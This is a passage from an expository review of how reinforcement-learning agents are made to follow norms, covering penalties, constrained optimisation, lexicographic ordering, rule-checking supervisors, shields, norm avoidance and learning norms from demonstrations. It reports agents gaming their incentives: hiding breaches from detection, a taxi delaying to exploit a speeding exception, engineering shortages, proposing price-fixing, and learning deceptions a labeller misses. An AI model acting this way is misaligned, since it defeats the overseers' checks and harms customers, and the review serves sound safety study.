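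The agent may also be able to influence that chance. Suppose it can spend 20 on hiding the breach, which cuts the chance of a fine to 2%:

| Fine | Average gain from an open breach | Average gain from a hidden breach |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 70 |
| 1,200 | −20 | 56 |
| 5,000 | −400 | −20 |

A fine of 1,200 stops the open breach but leaves the hidden one highly profitable. The formula rewards the agent as much for avoiding detection as for avoiding the breach.

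An engineer with a simulator has an advantage over a regulator, because the program can record every breach it recognises. If a breach earns the agent 100, any penalty above 100 is then enough to deter it. But setting the penalty far higher to be safe is unwise. If the program wrongly flags 5% of lawful discounts, a penalty of 1,000 reduces the agent's reward by an average of 50 per discount. If each discount earns only 40, the agent will stop offering them, even though no norm forbids them.

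*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) reports a test of penalties in a survival game. An agent trained only on the game's score killed harmless creatures for food in 95% of episodes, although it could have farmed instead. A kill was worth about 2.5 points. With a penalty of 10 per kill, the agent killed in only 1% of episodes, and its average score fell from 37.1 to 31.8. With a penalty of 1, it killed in 76% of episodes. The penalty of 10 worked here because the program could detect every kind of kill that counted, and because 10 was well above what a kill was worth.

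### A price or a prohibition

The legal scholar Robert Cooter, in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), distinguished a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. If one driver pays 50 for a parking space and another is fined 50 for blocking a fire exit, both payments are −50 in an agent's reward. But only the second driver has done something wrong, and that driver should not block the exit again, even if the space is worth 60.

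The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that people can treat a sanction as a price too. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), they had several Israeli day-care centres charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time and came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

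The parents had a sense of obligation that the fine could displace, but a Q-learner has none, so this does not mean that adding a penalty will make a learning agent behave worse. The comparison does show that a penalty fails to capture the idea that an act is forbidden. Suppose a penalty of 150 deters a breach worth 100, and then a shortage raises the gain to 400. The agent will start breaking the rule, while a person who regards the act as forbidden would not reconsider just because the profit had gone up. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to make amends, since refunding the customer after losing the 150 would only reduce its reward further.

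A charge is the right way to control some conduct. If a lorry's emissions cause harm valued at 30 and the journey is worth 200, a charge of 30 lets the journey go ahead and makes the operator take the harm into account. A designer therefore has to decide whether people object to the conduct itself or only to too much of it.

### A limit on the average

An engineer who does not know what a breach is worth can set a limit on breaches instead of a charge. A constrained Markov decision process does this by separating the reward R from the cost C:

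maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E[R] and E[C] are the averages per episode, and d is the limit. The usual way to solve the problem brings a charge back in. It combines both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = E[R] − λ (E[C] − d)

The agent learns to maximise L, while the program adjusts the multiplier λ after each round of training:

λ ← λ + η (Ĉ − d), but never below 0

Ĉ is the average cost in the latest round, and η determines the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 2 breaches a week, η is 1, and the penalty λ is 20. If the agent commits 6 breaches, λ rises to 24. If it commits 1 in the next round, λ falls to 23. These adjustments move the penalty towards the level that brings breaches down to the limit. If a shortage makes breaches more profitable, the penalty rises too, as long as training continues.

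The limit applies only to the average. Suppose the agent has ten chances a week to break the rule, each worth 25, and adapts fully to every change in λ. When λ is below 25, the agent takes all ten and λ rises by 8. When λ is above 25, the agent takes none and λ falls by 2. The agent therefore breaks the rule at every opportunity in one week out of five, which averages the 2 breaches a week that the designer specified. Most learners change more gradually, but the constraint does not rule out this pattern.

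A limit on the average breach does not rule out rare, serious ones. If a lender's agent has 10,000 customers and may overcharge them by an average of 1 each, it can overcharge every customer by 1 or a single customer by 10,000.

Singh and colleagues compared a Lagrangian agent with one that had a separate limit for every episode. The second agent's objective was

u = g · R − v

where v is the number of kills in the episode. With a limit of one kill, the factor g is almost 1 for up to one kill and almost 0 for two or more. If an episode without kills scores 34 and each kill adds 2.5, the agent's objective takes these values:

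| Kills in the episode | Game score | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 36.5 | 35.4 |
| 2 | 39.0 | −1.9 |

The program applies the formula to each episode before averaging, so a good episode cannot make up for a bad one. The agent also has to see its running total of kills, because the right action depends on whether it has used up its allowance. Giving that information to an agent with an ordinary penalty did not produce the same result.

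The researchers then compared agents with similar scores:

| What the agent was trained on | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one kill in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| At most 0.5 kills on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| A penalty of 1 per kill | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The difference between the first two rows is small, but it was much larger in a second task, in which the agent breached a norm with each unit of wood it cut beyond a quota. The agent with a limit for each episode exceeded the quota by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. However, Singh and colleagues trained each method only three times, and one of the runs in the second task collapsed.

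Both agents behaved roughly as their objectives specified. The agent allowed one kill used that allowance in about half of its episodes, so a limit on breaches can also act as permission to commit some. All the methods made the same trade-off between average score and average breaches, so an inspector who looked only at those averages could not have told the methods apart.

### Limits that hold with high probability

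A designer may want some assurance that an agent will stay within its limit before releasing it. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to provide this in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). Their requirement has the form

P(g(π) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g(π) is the harm policy π causes minus the permitted amount, and δ is the chance of error the designer will accept. The program picks a candidate policy using part of its data and tests it on the rest. It returns the policy only if the test indicates that the harm is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

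A lender might accept wrongful refusals in at most 2% of cases, with δ at 5%. If a test on 1,000 cases finds 10 wrongful refusals, the lender can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.7%, and the policy passes. If a test on 100 cases finds one, the observed rate is the same but the upper bound is about 4.7%, and the policy fails. An ordinary constrained learner would treat both results as 1%.

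Even when the average cost is almost certainly within its limit, single episodes can still involve grave breaches. To make these rare, the designer has to limit the chance of a bad episode, for example by requiring P(C > c) to be at most 1 in 10,000, where C is the cost of an episode and c is the largest cost allowed. Even if a test finds no bad episodes, it needs about 30,000 episodes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The result also holds only while conditions resemble those of the test, which may not be long in a market where competitors adapt to the agent.

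### Compliance first, profit second

Some norms should never be breached. A purchasing agent, for example, should not steal even once, however much money it would save. An engineer can express this as a lexicographic ordering, in which the agent prefers the policy with fewer breaches and compares profits only between policies with the same number of breaches.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) defines what makes an agent's policy ethical. Each agent receives an individual reward and two separate ethical scores, a negative one for breaking norms and a positive one for praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if no other policy does better on either ethical score. It is ethical-optimal if it also earns the most individual reward of all ethical policies.

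In one example, an agent finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish at another agent, get past without hitting anyone, or take it to a bin. In the table, w is the weight on the two ethical scores combined.

| Policy | Own reward | Ethical score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 4.67 − 10w |
| Get past without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 |
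| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w |

The first policy has the highest total when w is below 0.24, and the second when w is between 0.24 and 0.7. Above 0.7, using the bin gives the highest total, and a Q-learner trained with such a weight learnt to do so.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight exists in every problem with finitely many states and actions, provided that at least one ethical policy exists. Compare the ethical-optimal policy with any unethical one. The unethical policy may earn more reward, but it falls short on the ethical score, so it loses once

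w > (extra reward from the unethical policy) / (its ethical shortfall)

For the second policy in the table, this ratio is (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.7. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. One of these ratios is therefore the largest, and any weight above it makes every unethical policy score lower than an ethical one. A large enough penalty can thus produce the same conduct as a prohibition.

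The argument can fail when breaches can be arbitrarily small. If overcharging by x adds √x to profit and counts as a breach of size x, the agent's best choice at weight w is to overcharge by 1/(4w²). That is 0.25 at a weight of 1 and 0.0025 at a weight of 10, but never zero. If prices come in steps of 0.01, the problem is finite again and any weight above 10 stops the overcharging.

The necessary weight also depends on the situations the agent may face. In a simulated rescue dilemma in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always began at the same place, but guaranteeing ethical conduct from every possible state required a weight of 3.56. The hardest case was when the agent had almost reached its goal and had to turn back to save people from drowning. A sales agent one order short of its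 quarterly target might have a similar incentive to act unethically, and a designer who set the weight based on ordinary days would set it too low.

An agent doesn't need a weight between penalty and reward if it keeps separate tables of estimates for compliance and reward. The learner in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) finds the actions with the best compliance value and takes the most rewarding of them. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because multiplying every penalty by ten leaves the order of the actions unchanged. In Neufeld's Pac-Man trials, though, this learner settled on the same policy as a weighted one and still occasionally broke the rule.

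A strict ordering can also make the agent give up large earnings for a tiny reduction in risk. Suppose one pricing policy earns 100 with a 0.10% estimated chance of a breach, and another earns 1 with a 0.09% chance. The agent will choose the second, even if the difference in risk is only an estimation error. A designer can avoid this by treating all policies with an estimated risk below some threshold as equally compliant, but choosing the threshold again requires deciding how much risk is acceptable.

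### When every option breaks a norm

The guarantee of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues requires that ethical conduct be possible. If a shop has promised its last generator to two customers, the agent must break at least one promise. A Lagrangian agent cannot meet a limit of zero breaches in this case, so λ keeps rising until it reaches the engineer's cap. The penalty is the same whichever customer gets the generator, so the agent sells to whoever pays more. An agent that puts compliance first does the same, because the two options tie on compliance. Many people would say that the customer who received the first promise has the better claim, but a count of breaches does not reflect the order of the promises.

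Designers can also rank the norms. In Neufeld's example, a driver must obey the speed limit but must also get a dying child to hospital, and the second duty overrides the first, so the agent receives no penalty for speeding. That seems right when the emergency was outside the driver's control, but wrong when the agent created the conflict itself, as the shop did by making two promises, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid such conflicts. Neufeld leaves open how a program should distinguish the two cases.

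Some duties arise only after another is breached. For example, a seller must deliver on time, and a seller who is late must tell the customer. Neufeld shows that the two-table method can penalise an agent that breaks only the first duty as heavily as one that breaks both. The agent will then stay silent if telling the customer reduces its reward at all. Penalties that grow with the number of broken duties could correct this, but somebody would have to decide how much to add for staying silent.

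Members of a society may also disagree about how to rank an agent's rules. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot endangers its human colleagues by standing still, because moving either way would risk breaking one of its laws. Ranking the laws would let the robot act, but the ranking chosen affects what an agent does. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated self-driving car learnt to behave differently depending on how the researchers ranked safety, comfort and reaching its destination.

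Strict ranking can also make an agent miss chances to meet both duties. In the rescue dilemma, an agent that maximised a weighted total learnt that it could attend to something else first and still reach a drowning person in time, whereas another agent in the same study strictly put one duty before the other.

### Norms that a reward cannot express

All these designs assume that someone can write the norm as numbers attached to what the agent does. The standard kind is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that, in some environments, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. They proved this for each of three types of task: those that specify which policies are acceptable, those that rank policies, and those that rank sequences of events.

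One of their examples, with two states and two actions, can easily be recast as a shop that decides each morning and each evening whether to add a surcharge. The norm allows at most one surcharge a day, and adding none, one in the morning or one in the evening is equally acceptable. A reward that makes these three policies equally good must give the morning surcharge the same value as no morning surcharge, and likewise in the evening. Adding both surcharges must then be equally good, although the norm forbids it.

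The designer can rank the forbidden policy last by deducting 1 for every surcharge. But the agent then gets a higher reward for no surcharges than for one, although the norm does not rank none above one. If the agent is also rewarded for profit and each surcharge earns 3, any penalty below 3 leads to two surcharges a day and any penalty above 3 leads to none, so no fixed penalty makes the agent choose exactly one.

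Adding the missing history to the state solves this problem. If the agent's evening state records whether it added a surcharge that morning, the designer can penalise only a second surcharge. Singh and colleagues' running total of kills serves the same purpose. Abel and colleagues still focus on rewards that do not depend on history, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that learning from them becomes impractical. They also give algorithms that determine whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does.

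*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only by adding them up with fixed weights. Apart from trivial cases, such a reward cannot reproduce an ordering that puts compliance first, or an objective of maximising profit subject to a minimum level of compliance. This seems to contradict Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who found a weight that does reproduce the compliance-first ordering.

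The two results are compatible because one is about the best policy and the other about the ranking of all policies. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 per breach, and there are three policies:

| Policy | Profit | Chance of a breach | Profit minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best compliant policy | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Policy with rare breaches | 60 | 0.5% | 55 |
| Mediocre compliant policy | 50 | 0 | 50 |

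The objective ranks the best compliant policy first, as the designer intended. But if training never finds that policy, the agent will prefer the policy with rare breaches to the mediocre compliant one, whereas an agent that put compliance first would not. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking more informative because learners rarely find the best policy in complex environments. A proof about the best policy therefore gives limited reassurance about the policy a firm deploys.

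Skalse and Abate also discuss norms about what must remain possible, and prove that a Markov reward typically cannot express them. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. In business, a customer might have to be able to cancel a contract at any time, whether or not they ever do.

### From games to markets

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from settings without customers or competitors. Singh and colleagues used a survival game, and the other tests from 2025 and 2026 described above used a rescue scenario and a self-driving car. Vishwanath and colleagues' review of papers up to January 2024 lists 22 studies that changed the reward function but only three that used constrained or safe reinforcement learning, one of them in a simulated financial market. Research teams seldom used the same test settings, and they generally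 compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethical component, not with rival designs. The reviewed studies therefore provide little evidence on whether a penalty, a limit or an ordering works best in trade.

Breaches in trade may also be harder to detect. A program can easily count kills in a game, but it may miss a misleading statement, as may have happened with some of the penalised prosecutor's inventions in the courtroom experiment. Increasing the penalty's weight does not help with breaches that the program fails to record.

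Competition adds another difficulty, because a weight that is high enough against one set of rivals may be too low once they change their prices and the gain from a breach changes too. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez described guaranteeing that every agent in a group learns to behave ethically as an open problem, and proposed a method that makes all the agents put a shared ethical objective before their own. A market would need somebody with the authority to impose that objective on every firm, because an engineer who works for only one firm can change only that firm's agent.

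## Rule-checkers outside the agent, and agents that find loopholes

A program has to recognise a breach before it can penalise it, and most norms have definitions and exceptions that a simple count of events cannot handle. A normative supervisor is a separate program that stores norms as explicit rules and checks the agent's proposed actions against them. People can read the rules and change them without rewriting the agent.

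### From a description to a forbidden action

Neufeld illustrates the method with a traffic rule. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a red light with a cyclist close to its right side. The supervisor then works in four steps:

1. A labelling function turns the car's observations into simple facts, here "the light is red" and "a right turn would pass within 1 metre of an object".
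2. Counts-as rules build legal concepts from these facts. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within 1 metre of an object counts as unsafe.
3. A theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions, applies the prohibition and its exceptions. The exception for right turns requires safety, so the prohibition stands.
4. The supervisor removes the right turn from the list of available actions, and the car takes whichever remaining action it values most.

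If the cyclist were 3 metres away, the exception would override the prohibition and the right turn would stay on the list. Logicians call such rules defeasible, because an exception can defeat them. When every available action breaks some rule, the supervisor scores each action by how much of the rule system it violates and recommends the one that violates least.

The supervisor can also report breaches during training without blocking any actions. The learner then receives a penalty for each forbidden action and balances the penalty against its reward through a weight or an ordering, as in the designs described earlier.

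### Looking ahead with a shield

This supervisor checks only the next action. Suppose a shop must deliver within five days of an order, has nothing in stock and expects its next shipment in seven days. Accepting another order breaks no rule today, but it makes a late delivery certain.

A shield would block the order. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before the agent starts learning. They need a rough model of the environment and a set of rules in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". Their program treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the situations from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever moves the model allows the environment to make. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of those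 situations. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace any unsafe action the agent chooses.

The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything that can happen. Engineers can achieve this more easily for a car's brakes than for a market. Suppose the shop had ten days to deliver and its supplier usually took seven. If the model allowed for the supplier taking more than ten days, the shield would refuse every order beyond current stock. If the model ruled that out, the shield could accept orders that the shop would deliver late if a strike held up its supplies.

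Neufeld adds that temporal logic suits simple safety limits better than legal or ethical norms, because a person has to translate all the definitions and exceptions and may make mistakes. Extra rules can give a supervisor a little foresight. For example, the supervisor for the arcade game Pac-Man in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) forbids Pac-Man to stand still where a ghost could move into him and be eaten. But this rule covers only one step ahead, and a person had to think of it.

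### A Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts

In Pac-Man, the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can briefly eat the ghosts for extra points. Neufeld forbade this through a chain of rules: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

The main trial used a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost, which moved at random. An agent gained 500 points for winning and 200 for eating the ghost, and lost 500 points if it lost the game. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 test games.

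| Learner | Supervisor blocks actions in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained with a norm penalty | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Plain | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with a norm penalty | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The plain learner earned about 170 points a game from eating ghosts, more than a third of its score. The supervisor blocked this without teaching the learner another way to play, and the learner then lost most of its games. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back because it learns that it may not enter a private road only when it gets there. If it had known the rule when it set off, it would have chosen a different route.

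The learner trained with a penalty had adapted to the rule but still ate a ghost about once every seven games. With the supervisor added, it ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when Pac-Man collided with the ghost just as he ate the power pellet. This combination also had the highest score in the table. So the plain learner did badly under supervision because the rule was added after its training, not because the rule made the game unwinnable. A firm that attaches a rule-checker to a finished pricing agent could see a similar drop in performance.

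The size of the drop depends on the game. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the plain learner won about as often with supervision (91.1%) as without it (90.8%), although its score fell by about a fifth. The supervised agent still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. Neufeld thinks it sometimes got trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. A learner trained with a weighted penalty ate 34 without any supervisor, presumably because it had learnt to avoid some of these traps. A learner that put compliance strictly first never left its starting position, where it could not break the rule.

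Neufeld then changed the rules in the larger maze to permit eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The supervised plain learner ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The learner trained with a penalty continued to avoid both, because its inputs recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. After Neufeld added colour to the inputs, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. A sales agent could have the same problem with a law that protects consumers but not companies if its inputs do not show which of the two a customer is.

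In these trials the supervisor could tell from the game itself whether a move would eat a ghost. The ghosts also gained nothing from the rule, whereas a competitor who knows what a supervised agent may not do can exploit the restriction. The results are useful evidence on how to combine training with checking, but they don't show how well a supervisor would recognise a misleading email.

### Weighing the arguments of several parties

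People often agree on a norm but disagree about its exceptions. Alcaraz therefore built a supervisor that stores a separate set of arguments for each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, and records which arguments attack which.

In one example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road, which a norm forbids. The company argues that taxis may stop briefly for passengers. The police argue that the taxi doesn't need this exception because a car park within 40 metres has free spaces. The program accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if arguments it has already accepted defeat all the attackers. Nothing attacks the police's argument, so the program accepts it, and it defeats the company's. The norm therefore stands, and the learner receives a penalty of −1.

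When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides between them. If the ranking doesn't settle it, the program treats the norm as not in force, so a deadlock favours the agent. Somebody has to choose and rank the stakeholders and write their arguments. A lender that built such a supervisor for its own agent could rank itself above its borrowers or leave them out.

The agent needs the stored arguments only during training. A company can remove them before deployment to keep the stakeholders' information private, and reconnect them after an accident to establish which norms applied. But the deployed agent then lacks the kind of live check that stopped nearly all the remaining breaches in Neufeld's small grid.

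Alcaraz tested the supervisor on a simulated taxi, which learnt to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In a second version of the simulation, the taxi lost nothing by waiting before it picked up its passenger. The rules in this version allowed it to speed in the evening with a passenger on board, because the passenger was late. The taxi learnt to wait until evening so that it could drive fast, and it earned the maximum reward without any violations.

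### When the agent creates its own exception

The taxi's behaviour is an example of norm avoidance. Alcaraz's formal definition of the term separates complying with a norm from not violating it. An agent that does what a norm forbids fails to comply, even if an exception applies, but it violates the norm only if no exception applies. Norm avoidance is non-compliance under an exception without a good excuse. The definition gives two conditions:

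1. An outside cause triggered the exception, and the agent has no way to reach its goal while complying.
2. The exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

As worded, the definition requires an agent to meet both conditions, but the thesis's worked examples accept either one as an excuse.

To decide who caused an exception, the learner keeps another table of estimates, Q_D, alongside those for reward and violations. Its values run from 0, if the norm will stay in force, to −1, if an exception is certain to arise. The agent is responsible for the exception if it takes action a in state s although some other available action x had a better value:

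Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a)

This test doesn't require anyone to know what the agent intended. Suppose a law forbids shops to raise the price of bottled water in a heatwave unless their stock falls below 20 bottles. With a normal order from the supplier, the chance of running that low is 5%, and with a small order it is 90%. The values of Q_D are −0.05 and −0.9, so an agent that places the small order is responsible for the shortage. Its plans might compare like this:

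| Plan | Violations | Uses of an exception the agent created | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order normally and keep the price | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Order too little and raise the price | 0 | 1 | 130 |
| Order normally and raise the price anyway | 1 | 0 | 150 |

A learner that minimises violations and then maximises profit will create the shortage. Under Alcaraz's simplest remedy, called Lex, the agent takes the plans with the fewest violations, keeps those that rely least on exceptions it created, and then chooses the most profitable. It therefore orders normally and leaves the price unchanged.

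A second method, Lex-C, also covers exceptions the agent did not create. If an obstacle blocks the road, the norm allows a car to drive on the pavement, but under Lex-C the car takes a detour if there is one. The third, Lex-O, lets an agent use an exception that arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal. In the thesis's example, a household's energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. An agent that draws less just to qualify is avoiding the norm, but one that did so to leave energy for its neighbours may buy from the grid.

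Alcaraz compared the methods on six problems. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. The problems have only a few states and no randomness, and the thesis itself defines correct behaviour. The results confirm that the methods work as designed, but Alcaraz acknowledges that no existing method is guaranteed to prevent norm avoidance.

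Lex-O also depends heavily on the goals that the owner lists. If the shop's owner adds "keep stocks low" as a goal, the agent may have an excuse for running short of water. All three methods can miss cases where agents create exceptions for one another, as Alcaraz points out. If the heatwave law depended on the total stock in a district, two shops could take turns, one holding back supplies while the other raised its price, and neither would be responsible for the exception it used.

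Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, but Alcaraz treats them as separate problems that can occur together. An agent that hacks its reward scores well while doing badly at its real task. The taxi did its real task of delivering the passenger, but it got round the speed limit. The natural remedy for reward hacking is to correct the reward, while the natural remedy for norm avoidance is to change who may rely on an exception. The distinction is less clear if the designer's real goal includes respect for the purpose of the speed limit, because the taxi then did badly at that goal.

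The formal definition is also narrower than the everyday idea of a loophole. It excludes the simulated workers who bunched their income to pay less tax, because they complied with every rule and so needed no exception. If a rule forbids only agreements, the definition wouldn't cover pricing agents that keep prices high without one. Lawmakers would have to rewrite the rule to forbid what those agents do.

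### Who decides what is deceptive?

All these methods take the labels as given. Alcaraz describes three ways to produce them: a simple formula, such as comparing a car's speed with the limit; a function that counts something, such as nearby cars; or another AI system, such as a language model, that extracts facts from text or images. The first two work well for prices, dates and stock levels. Labels such as "deceptive" and "collusive" are much harder to produce, and Alcaraz regards extracting facts from complex environments as a long-standing unsolved problem.

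An error in a label affects everything that follows, including the "provable" compliance in the title of Neufeld's paper, which is provable only from the labels. A missing label can also work as permission. Alcaraz's supervisor treats a prohibition as broken only if it can derive the forbidden fact, so if the labeller overlooks a lie, the supervisor proceeds as if there had been none.

There is a good case for using a language model as the labeller. One of the vending-machine agents proposed price-fixing under the name "market stabilization", which a language model might catch but a list of banned words would not. A model can also read every email an agent sends, which few firms could afford to have staff do, and compare statements with private records, as the auditor did in the contract-bidding experiment. For some tasks, researchers can first check the model's accuracy, as Hackenburg and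 colleagues did against professional fact-checkers in their British study.

One problem is false alarms. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages, of which 100 are deceptive, and the labeller catches 90% of the deceptive ones but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The labeller will flag 90 deceptive messages and 495 honest ones. A supervisor that blocks every flagged message will mostly block honest messages, and 10 deceptive ones will still get through.

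A more serious problem arises when the labels are used to train the agent. Suppose the 90 deceptive messages that the labeller catches contain invented prices, while the 10 it misses leave out an important fact. Penalties will teach the agent to stop inventing prices, but omissions will still earn reward. If the agent ends up sending 100 misleading omissions, the same labeller that used to catch 90% of its deceptive messages will catch none. Accuracy measured before training is a poor predictor of accuracy afterwards. In Pac-Man, the best results came from training with the supervisor's penalties and keeping the supervisor on during play. This combination is riskier with a fallible labeller, because the agent learns to do what the final check will miss.

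Collusion poses a different difficulty, since there may be no text to read. A language model can recognise an email that proposes a minimum price, but it can't determine from a log in which two shops both charge 1.775 whether they are colluding or have high costs. It also has no special way to work out the competitive price.

Counts-as rules could give language models a more modest role. The supervisor can ask the model whether an email mentions a competing quote, and what the figure is, rather than whether the email is deceptive. Ordinary code can then look up the lowest quote the agent has received, and a written rule can state that claiming a lower one counts as deception. If an agent with a best quote of 1.35 tells a supplier that it has been offered 1.00, the program can flag the message without judging its honesty. People can read and dispute the rule, and they can easily check the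 model's answer. This method covers false claims about recorded facts, but not misleading omissions or promises the agent doesn't mean to keep.

For those cases, a firm could use a language model to select messages for people to read, and keep the model's verdicts out of the agent's reward. Staff could also read a random sample of the messages the model passed. If the share of deceptive messages in that sample rises while the model flags fewer messages, the agent has probably found a form of deception the model misses.

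## Teaching agents norms from human behaviour and judgement

Someone has to write the rules for a rule-checker, but many norms are unwritten. Engineers can instead try to infer these norms from what people do or from the conduct they say they prefer.

### What an avoided shortcut reveals

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. The inferred reward can also guide an agent in situations the record doesn't cover, whereas an imitation policy only copies the recorded actions.

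Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards can explain the same conduct. A shopkeeper who never raises prices may care about fairness, fear losing customers or dislike changing the labels. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) narrows the possibilities by assuming that the person's goal is already known and inferring only the extra penalties that would explain why they don't pursue it in the most efficient way.

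Suppose that couriers earn 10 for a delivery and that each step costs them 4. A path across a garden takes two steps, so it is worth 10 − 8 = 2. The way round takes four steps and is worth 10 − 16 = −6. Nothing in this reward forbids crossing the garden, yet 95 out of 100 couriers go round. The method assumes that people usually choose better routes but sometimes make mistakes, so that the probability of a route is proportional to e^(reward). Without a hidden penalty, the odds in favour of the shortcut would be e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. The observed odds are 5 to 95, so the penalty c for crossing the garden must satisfy

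e^(8 − c) = 5 / 95

which gives c ≈ 10.9. An agent with this penalty goes round the garden, but it would cross if the shortcut saved more than 10.9. Glazier and colleagues call such a penalty a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard one that rules the act out. If all 100 couriers had gone round, the best-fitting penalty would be infinite, and the record could not show whether an emergency would justify crossing.

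In grid worlds of 81 squares, with 100 demonstrations at a time, the method almost never inferred a penalty where none existed. It also learnt faster and earned more on a new grid when it kept the penalties it had inferred on an earlier one. But Glazier and colleagues did not count the penalties it missed. If no sensible route passes near a forbidden square, the demonstrations contain no information about it. Similarly, the behaviour of salespeople who never had a chance to profit from a lie does not show whether they would tell one.

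The method also depends on a correct account of what people want. If the couriers go round the garden because they like to buy coffee on the way, the method will infer a rule that doesn't exist.

### Switching between two policies

People who can demonstrate a norm may not be especially good at the task. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, therefore trained one policy to follow a norm and another to maximise reward, and let a third program switch between them. The setting was Pac-Man, and the norm was not to eat ghosts, as in Neufeld's trials. Neufeld stated that norm explicitly, whereas this agent had to infer it from 100 demonstrations. A program supplied the demonstrations instead of people. It avoided ghosts but made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error.

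The norm-following policy ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 on average, compared with 1,676 for the reward-seeking policy. The third program, called the orchestrator, learnt which policy to use at each step from a combined reward:

(1 − λ) × game reward + λ × inferred reward

Both parts included an estimate of later rewards. With moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the reward-seeking policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, then used the norm-following policy while he could eat ghosts. An inspector can see which policy is in control at any moment, but not why that policy selects a particular move.

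The agent's behaviour changed abruptly with λ: it ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when λ was above 0.22. On the game's scale, the inferred penalty for eating a ghost was roughly 930 points, while the game awarded 200. If only these immediate amounts counted, the penalty and reward would balance at λ = 200 / 1,130, or about 0.18, which is close to the observed tipping point. Although the agent had learnt from demonstrations that eating ghosts was bad, whether it ate them depended on the engineer's choice of λ. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work might learn λ from demonstrations too.

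Glazier and colleagues object that this design doesn't let anyone extract the rule and reuse it elsewhere. Their method produces a separate penalty for each feature of the environment, so a person can read the penalties and apply them in another setting.

### Moral rewards for language models

Developers teach language models norms mainly through people's judgements of the models' answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The reward then reflects the raters' values without stating them, and those values depend on whom the developer hires. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model instead judges answers against a written list of principles. Anyone can read the principles, but the model still has to interpret words such as "harmful" in each case.

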